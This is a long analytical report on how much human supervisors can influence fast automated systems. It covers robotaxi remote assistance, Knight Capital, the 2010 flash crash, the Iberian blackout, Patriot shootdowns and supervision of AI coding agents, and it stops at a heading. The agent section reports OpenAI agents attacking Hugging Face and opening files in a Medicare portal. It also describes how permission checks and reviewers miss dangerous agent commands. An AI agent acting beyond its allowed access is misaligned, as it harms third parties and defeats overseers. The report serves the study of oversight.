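Robotaxis have no operator on board, but companies employ remote staff to help when a car cannot decide what to do. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistants give advice but do not steer. Only a separate US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026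 report on seven companies.

Remote assistants are not meant to prevent a crash in its last seconds. A Waymo travelling at 17 mph was already braking when it hit a student in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

Markey's office is concerned about latency, the time data takes to travel between the car and the assistant. Waymo puts this at 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A round trip abroad takes half a second, during which a car at 30 mph travels almost 7 m. That delay would be serious if the assistant were steering, but for a stationary car waiting for an answer, it matters much less than the wait for a free assistant.

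Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds on average, 70 assistants could handle 140 requests a minute. With 130 requests arriving at random each minute, the average wait would be about three seconds. If demand rose by 15 per cent, to 150 requests a minute, the queue would grow by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than two minutes to reach an assistant.

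### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion.

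At 5:46 pm San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later. Having each car wait for approval was cautious, but it was unsafe for the people who needed the fire engine.

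Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people retrieved it after the rest. These figures do not measure the assistants' influence, because some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and Waymo says nobody can be sure that a car needed help without reviewing each stop.

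The cause of the delays is also less certain than Waymo's filing suggests. The filing mentions only the surge in requests, but CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports both that the assistance system was overwhelmed and that the cars lost contact when the mobile network failed. More assistants would shorten a queue but could not reach a car that had no connection. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping each car separately might not clear the jam.

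Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies. Waymo has instead focused on reducing the number of requests its cars send. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals triggers an internal alert. This should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would cause many cars to request help with other problems at once.

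### A wrong answer

A prompt answer can also make the outcome worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) do not explain why the assistant got it wrong.

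The car was right to wait, and the law required it only to keep waiting. A remote-assistance log could still record the exchange as a success, because the assistant answered and the car moved on. All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed it. None of the companies disclosed how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the answers are wrong.

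## Markets, power grids and air defence: reconstructions of fast failures

Trading firms and grid operators log events to the second or finer, so after a failure, investigators can often match each human action with what the machine was doing at that moment. A military inquiry can try to do the same for a missile crew.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

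The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so orders with that setting started the old code on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old code when an order was complete, and had not retested the code. The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling after orders were complete, and in 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades.

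The first warning came at 8:01 am, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and the old code. It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. They took longer to understand it because the account collected positions from several sources. The monitoring tool showed positions but not their limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

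Staff made the failure worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, because those servers then began running the old code too. The SEC doesn't say when they did this, so how much it added to the losses is unknown. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable response when a system fails straight after an update, and it would have worked if the new code had been at fault. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but Knight had given its technologists no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and they looked for the fault while the router went on trading.

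The fault cost Knight about $10 million a minute on average. If disconnecting the router would have cost, say, $200,000 a minute in lost business, staff should have disconnected it as soon as they thought there was more than a 2 per cent chance of a fault this serious. They did not know the rate of loss at the time, which is a good reason to work out such a rule beforehand.

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both what it had bought and what it had sold short. The table shows how much Knight would have lost if it had stopped the orders earlier, assuming the positions grew at a steady rate and the loss stayed in proportion to them.

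| Trading stops | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after 0.8 s | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses would probably have been smaller than this, since the failed repair must have sped up the trading. Even so, no human could have matched an automatic stop at the limit. Such a low limit might also have halted the router on ordinary days, a risk Knight would have had to weigh. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

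Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

A much larger market failure had occurred two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell about $4 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The recovery began just after an automatic pause in trading.

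FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official timeline. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. Investors trading for more than a quick profit sold about 80,000 contracts in total but bought only about 50,000, so short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000. At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the exchange operator CME halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. According to Drum (2010), prices stabilised and then rose after trading resumed.

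In slides on their preliminary findings, the SEC and CFTC (the US futures regulator) also date the start of the rebound to the pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). CME Group (2010) says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME ran the safeguard and had an interest in praising it, but its explanation is supported by the fact that the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, so the rebound cannot have started because the big seller stopped. Low prices might still have attracted buyers at about the same moment without a pause, and a single event cannot rule this out. The pause also did not end the disorder, since a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about 2:45.

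Five seconds is about twice the average time that drivers in experiments need to take back control of a car. A trader might cancel an order in that time but could hardly work out why the market was falling. Trading programs probably did much of the adjusting during the pause, so the exchange staff who had earlier chosen its trigger and length had the most influence over those five seconds. The fund manager's staff had thirteen minutes before the pause to stop the algorithm.

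Regulators then introduced pauses long enough for people to think. In June 2010 the SEC approved rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The halts apply across all US stock markets, presumably because sellers could otherwise take their orders to one that was still open. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well, though it might be too short after major news, and did not ask for a complete redesign.

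### Minutes and seconds in the Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, led by two from countries the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. Supplying more reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing more lowers it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

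A different problem came first that morning, when power swung back and forth across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators reduced Spain's exports to France, switched the direct-current link between the two countries to a fixed power flow, and connected additional lines in Spain. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of lines at 11. It estimates that damping, which describes how quickly swings die away, rose from near zero to about 6 per cent in the first episode and 4 per cent in the second. The swings stopped both times.

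The same measures raised the voltage. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies more reactive power than it absorbs, so connecting lines adds to the supply, and cutting exports can leave lines more lightly loaded. The voltage stayed within the operating range at that stage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of slides on the findings, but it then began to climb again.

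| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise, and large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW over the next 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
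| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

The renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that with a typical setting, a 500 MW cut in output would reduce absorption by about 100 megavars. The Granada disconnection removed another 165 megavars of absorption. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection systems then disconnected them too.

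Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and another 22 seconds before the grid began to lose synchronism. Albustami and Taha report the panel's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that regulates voltage automatically, such as suitably controlled generators, could have limited the rise. Spain still had reactors available to lower the voltage, with only about 58 per cent of their capacity connected at 12:32, but operators needed time to decide on and carry out each switching operation. They had disconnected some of these reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low during the swings.

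The voltage readings gave grid operators little reason to hurry. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was 417.9 kilovolts, below the upper limits of 435 in Spain and 420 in Portugal. The plant's protection system responded to the voltage on the other side of the transformer, which grid operators often cannot see. Even an operator who could react instantly might therefore have left the reactors as they were.

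Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid, also failed to stop the collapse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that load shedding worked as designed. But it was designed mainly to protect the grid from a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers does not correct excess voltage and can make it worse by reducing the load on the lines.

### Whether the grid operators helped

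Venkatasubramanian and colleagues write that connecting the lines worsened the overvoltage that led to the blackout. The panel also lists the lower line loading after the operators' measures as a contributing factor. The operators may still have been right to act, because the Spanish swings might have caused a blackout half an hour earlier, though they might also have died away by themselves. In August 1996, swings on the lines between Oregon and California grew from 25 to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds and blacked out much of the western United States.

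To estimate how much the measures changed the outcome, analysts would have to simulate the half hour without them, and also with milder ones. Connecting lines may have been more useful before the operators reduced exports than afterwards. In a small textbook network that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues simulated, doubling the connecting lines from two to four raised damping by 3.8 percentage points when the lines carried about 500 MW, but by less than half a point when they carried 85 MW. This result cannot establish what would have happened in Spain, but it suggests that connecting lines and reducing exports may have partly duplicated each other's benefit while both raised the voltage.

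The operators therefore dealt successfully with the danger they could see, but doing so reduced their protection against another. They had about ten minutes to restore it between the end of the second episode and the final voltage rise. They reconnected some reactors, which helped keep the voltage stable until 12:32. pv magazine reports that they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed from generators and what generators were providing. Without that view, they could not easily tell that they needed to do more.

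Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and blames generators that did not regulate voltage as the rules required. The company has an obvious interest in this account, but its claim that reactors cannot replace fast regulation by generators agrees with the panel's view of the last seconds. The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors and asked generators to regulate voltage wherever possible, but it did not assign liability.

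Operators could also act earlier if they knew that the next disconnection might start a cascade. Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates whether a given event would push the voltage at other plants past their disconnection thresholds before the available controls could respond. In simulations, it flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the period it examined. Its usefulness in a control room would depend on how many harmless events it also flagged and on whether operators had data about plants' protection settings, which they often lack.

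### The Patriot shootdowns

Air-defence crews sometimes have a minute or less to decide, and pausing to think puts them at risk of being hit. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in all.

The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft gave no identification signal that the battery could read, and the crew lacked the communications equipment for a fuller picture of the airspace. They fired, believing they were acting in self-defence. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting would have been wrong if the object had been a missile, and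 the crew had little evidence beyond the software's classification.

Much of the outcome depended on choices other people had made long before. The software's criteria for this type of missile were broad because they had to cover many weapons from around the world. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such procedures suit a heavy missile attack, but most of what flew over Iraq in 2003 was friendly. Operators could veto an engagement in automatic mode, but a veto adds little if they know only what the system displays. They also had only seconds to use it, according to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the US Army.

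### How well advance limits work

The table puts the cases side by side.

| Case | Time budget | First warning | Human act | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes of faulty trading | Emails 89 minutes before trading opened | Removed the new code from seven servers | Increased the faulty trading |
| Flash crash | 13 minutes from the start of the large sale to the pause | Shrinking number of buy orders | None before the automatic pause | Nothing |
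| Spain, power swings | A few minutes per episode | The swings themselves | Cut exports and connected lines | Stopped the swings and raised the voltage |
| Spain, final voltage rise | 57 seconds to the first large disconnection | Rising voltage | None in time | Nothing |
| Tornado shootdown | About one minute | Missile symbol on the display | Fired | Destroyed a friendly aircraft |

As time runs short, human influence may shift to the limits, thresholds and pauses that people have set beforehand. The flash crash fits this pattern, but Knight Capital fits it only in part. A working limit could have stopped Knight's router within a second, while the staff failed to stop it for 45 minutes. The staff still had ample time to disconnect it, but no rule required them to.

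Some of the Spanish grid's preset thresholds spread the failure. Plant owners set overvoltage protection to save their equipment, but when many plants disconnected in succession, the grid lost the absorption that had been holding the voltage down. At some plants, the thresholds were lower than the rules required, or the protection acted at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Load shedding worked as intended, but its designers had prepared for a different emergency. A preset response takes effect just as quickly when its design is flawed, as happened when software on the Boeing 737 MAX kept lowering the nose because of one faulty sensor.

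A pause depends less on foreseeing the cause of the trouble. CME's safeguard could halt trading without identifying the seller or judging whether the fall in prices was justified, because it left that to traders and their programs. But a pause only works if the system can stop safely. A futures market can close for five seconds with little harm, but a power grid has to match supply and demand continuously, and an air defence battery that pauses under missile attack may be destroyed.

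These cases probably make limits set in advance look worse than they are, because successful stops seldom lead to an inquiry, just as drivers' successful takeovers seldom do. A fair judgment would require records of how often the limits stopped real faults and how often they interrupted something harmless.

### Warnings with time to spare

People can also miss slow failures. In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's staff received more than one email a minute, and nobody acted on them. The faulty counter had been on the servers for seven years. In October 2011, about ten months before the disaster, another part of the firm had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticises Knight for fixing only the system involved and not asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

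Grid operators also had time to act. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the first significant voltage variations began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. A power station in Andalusia had dropped out of the day's schedule the evening before, and another had replaced it overnight. On the morning of the 28th, the Spanish operator checked the grid's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. Power Magazine reports that the root causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe. The rules on voltage limits and on how renewable plants should behave predated both failures, and regulators could have changed them without time pressure.

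These signals, like the warning that UBS ignored before its trading losses, stand out more in hindsight. Voltages vary on many days without a blackout, and a trading firm's systems produce many messages that need no response. A warning helps only if somebody is responsible for reading it and knows what to do next. The SEC thought that Knight could have prevented the disaster by making the emails part of its routine monitoring or by having a second technician check the installation. Either precaution would have taken minutes, at a time when nobody was under pressure.

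## Supervising AI agents: user studies, usage records and incidents

An AI agent built on a language model reads and edits files, runs commands, installs programs and sends data over the internet, and it chooses most of these steps itself. Most people who supervise these agents are software developers. They seldom face deadlines as strict as a driver's, but an agent can act faster than they can read, and some run several agents at once.

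Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and a developer needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Checking one minute of work then takes two and a half minutes for one agent, or seven and a half for three. If the agents wait for approval, the developer can approve only four actions a minute across all three. If they do not wait, the developer sees most actions only after they have taken effect, and the outcome depends on whether they can still be undone.

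### Actions that can and cannot be undone

Developers have more time to intervene when an agent's action can be undone. If an agent overwrites a file and the old version still exists, the developer can restore it an hour or a week later with little loss. If the agent is about to delete the only copy, the developer has to stop the command before it runs. Publishing confidential data is similarly hard to undo, because other people may copy the data before anyone takes it down.

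Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale the company used to grade harm by its programming agent, Claude Code. A fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines the size of the harm with its permanence, but only permanence affects the time budget. Permanence depends on circumstances, since a company with a recent backup can restore the deleted rows.

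Even a reversible mistake gets harder to correct with time. Other developers build on the faulty code, and if the program has been writing wrong figures into a database for weeks, restoring the old version does not correct them.

If only 3 per cent of the agent's actions in the example were irreversible, checking just those would take 4.5 seconds per minute of its work, so one developer could in principle supervise a dozen agents. But somebody would have to identify the irreversible actions beforehand, and the same command can be harmless or very damaging depending on the context. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if it goes to the team's private repository but a leak if it goes to a public one.

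### Approving one command after another

By default, Claude Code originally asked the user's permission for each action. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading the requests.

The company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers had as long as they liked to read each request, so a time limit does not explain why most of them missed the danger.

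The override rate would be almost useless for detecting this problem. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and users catch such commands as often as the testers did. They would reject 30 of every 1,000 requests, but only about one rejection in 220 would stop a dangerous command. If users stopped catching dangerous commands altogether, the override rate would not visibly change.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. But the decline within a session fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The programmer Simon Willison also accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but points out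 that the automatic check still lets through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of these rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but a user who asks for changes has presumably read the plan. Users also approve a plan before the agent acts, when it is still easy to change their minds. However, the agent may later depart from the plan.

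### From approving to interrupting

Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In a study of Claude Code published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as new users having little need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

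Part of the change may simply come from users replacing the default settings with ones they prefer, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who kept using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

The interruption rate does not measure how soon people interrupt after a mistake, or how often they stop an agent that was doing the right thing. The longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

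By the summer of 2026, users started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. This default shifts some human influence from users to the people who write the check's rules, as limits set in advance do in other automated systems.

### What developers do besides approving

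Usage logs record approvals and interruptions but not what people were trying to achieve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about this in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four kinds of oversight work. Before the agent starts, developers set limits, for example by listing things the agent must never delete, and plan the task with the agent, often splitting it into small pieces. They may then watch the agent work, and afterwards they review the result.

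Most of the developers never made a point of following the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at it only skimmed. They usually gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so waiting for the result was easier than following along. Some noticed when a run took unusually long, which they had learned to treat as a sign that the agent was losing track of the task.

Noticing trouble during a run did not always help. One developer said that giving the agent better information midway failed to get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Stopping an agent may be more reliable than correcting it, but it can waste all the agent's work so far. That gives developers a reason to let a doubtful run continue, just as a slow reset gives operators a reason not to press an emergency stop.

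Reviewing the agent's code is also slow, because developers find it harder to understand code they did not write. If they ask the agent to fix something, it may change other parts too, so they have to read everything again. One developer still approved every line of code meant for a larger system. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes meant only for demonstrations, where a mistake would do little harm.

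Most developers took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. They did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same technology company as the researchers. The interviews also took place before agents routinely ran for long periods, so watching them may matter more now.

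### Active but missing the defect

Passing tests are a poor guide to whether code is correct when the tests do not cover the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples or question the agent, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

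They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. The table follows the main route to a fix.

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Participant produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
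| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages.

Participants failed most often at choosing what to check. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In about half the tasks, participants never produced evidence that revealed the error. In another five, they produced it but did not see what it meant.

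Asking participants how confident they were would have told a supervisor almost nothing about whether a defect remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.3 when they fixed a silent defect and 4.1 when they did not. Asking how thoroughly they had checked would have helped a little more, since they generally rated their thoroughness higher on the tasks where they caught the defect.

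Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not fix. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more defects. Participants also went longer without typing when they fixed a defect, presumably because they were reading or thinking, so keystrokes would have been a misleading measure of attention.

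Programming knowledge mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, whereas frequent users of agents did no better or worse than others. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, so these percentages are rough.

Participants also improved after they learned how they had done. They fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51 per cent in the last three. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second half, but they targeted them better and understood the results more often. A visible defect may have made them more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the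 second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

All the tasks were short, and at least one participant put in less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. The chance of fixing a defect ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so 39 per cent is not a general success rate for people who supervise agents. The experiment does show that people can have enough time, stay active and feel sure of their work without affecting the error that matters.

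### Twice as much code to review

In companies, developers submit code changes as pull requests, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged into the shared code or rejected. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff to double their output with AI.

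By the end, active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month on average, up from 21.2 in early 2025. This figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do.

| Share of pull requests | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
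| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers did at least as much work as before. If the first column also holds for early 2025, the number of pull requests that received a human comment grew by about two thirds. But the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

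In other organisations, the work of the people who rely most on agents also gets the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 AI organisations. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use throughout the period. For operators of whole fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30 per cent. In a fixed group of active projects it fell only to 40 per cent, so part of the apparent decline comes from a change in which projects the data includes.

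Reviewers may also be sensible about what they skip. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that do skip reviews do so for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes, which suggests that they consider risk. By contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster than core members. *3100 Opinions* gives every project equal weight, so a few large projects with little review would hardly affect its figure for the typical project.

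Review speed is also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than humans' did, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. The paper suggests that agents may have received simpler tasks. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge.

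### Why steady revert rates prove little

Two findings from the company that He and colleagues studied are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which cancel earlier changes, fell slightly, though it might have risen if weaker review had let more defects through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature.

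A stable revert rate does not show that review still works, because developers can revert only the defects they find. Suppose 4 per cent of merged changes are seriously defective and developers find and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2 per cent, and another 2 per cent of changes remain defective. If the defective share doubles to 8 per cent and developers find only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but 6 per cent of changes remain defective. With 3.1 times as many changes, the number of undiscovered defects is more than nine times as high.

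He and colleagues give further reasons for caution. Developers may use AI for safer changes, the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts, and neither reverts nor quick fixes capture service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The merge rate is even less informative, because approval became easier to get.

The flat rates may also have a more reassuring explanation. The AI reviewers may catch as many defects as the humans did, or the human reviews may never have caught many. To tell these possibilities apart, the company would need to know how many defects reviewers miss and compare similar changes with and without human review.

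### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem will grow because "oversight degrades the overseer". They fear a feedback loop as well as the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such output, and users will then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not measure whether it has happened.

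They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that the user's task is different. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often partway through a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

The available studies neither confirm nor rule out a lasting decline. The testers got worse within a session, which could be fatigue that a break would cure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, frequent users of agents were no worse at finding defects. But a study of 36 people could miss a moderate difference, and people who use agents often may have started with more skill. Only a study that follows the same people for months or years could separate these explanations.

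Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work and present it for review as a whole, so that people make fewer, better-informed decisions. This suits reversible work, but if the unit includes deleting the only copy of something, the review has to come before that step.

### Incidents that companies discovered late

Two incidents in 2026 show how long a company can take to notice what its AI agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not identify them as the likely source until 20 July, when it was too late to stop the attack but still possible to prevent another.

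In June, an OpenAI agent opened files in a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, one to three months later. Opening a file leaves it intact, so its owner may not notice, but nobody can take back what the agent has read.

The dates do not show how much of either delay was avoidable. That depends on when evidence first reached somebody who could have acted on it. Searching the records also takes time. An agent that takes ten actions a minute for three days leaves about 43,000 actions to review, which would take one person 180 hours at 15 seconds each. An automatic alert could shorten the search, but only if somebody reads it, and staff at Knight Capital generally did not read their warning emails. These two cases also cannot show how long detection usually takes, since incidents that are caught quickly seldom become public.

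## How to test human influence in simulation and in service

To measure how much a person's intervention changes the outcome, testers need to compare outcomes with and without it. In a simulator, they can produce both. In service, taking control away from people may be unsafe, so testers have to rely on weaker comparisons.

### The same failure in three conditions

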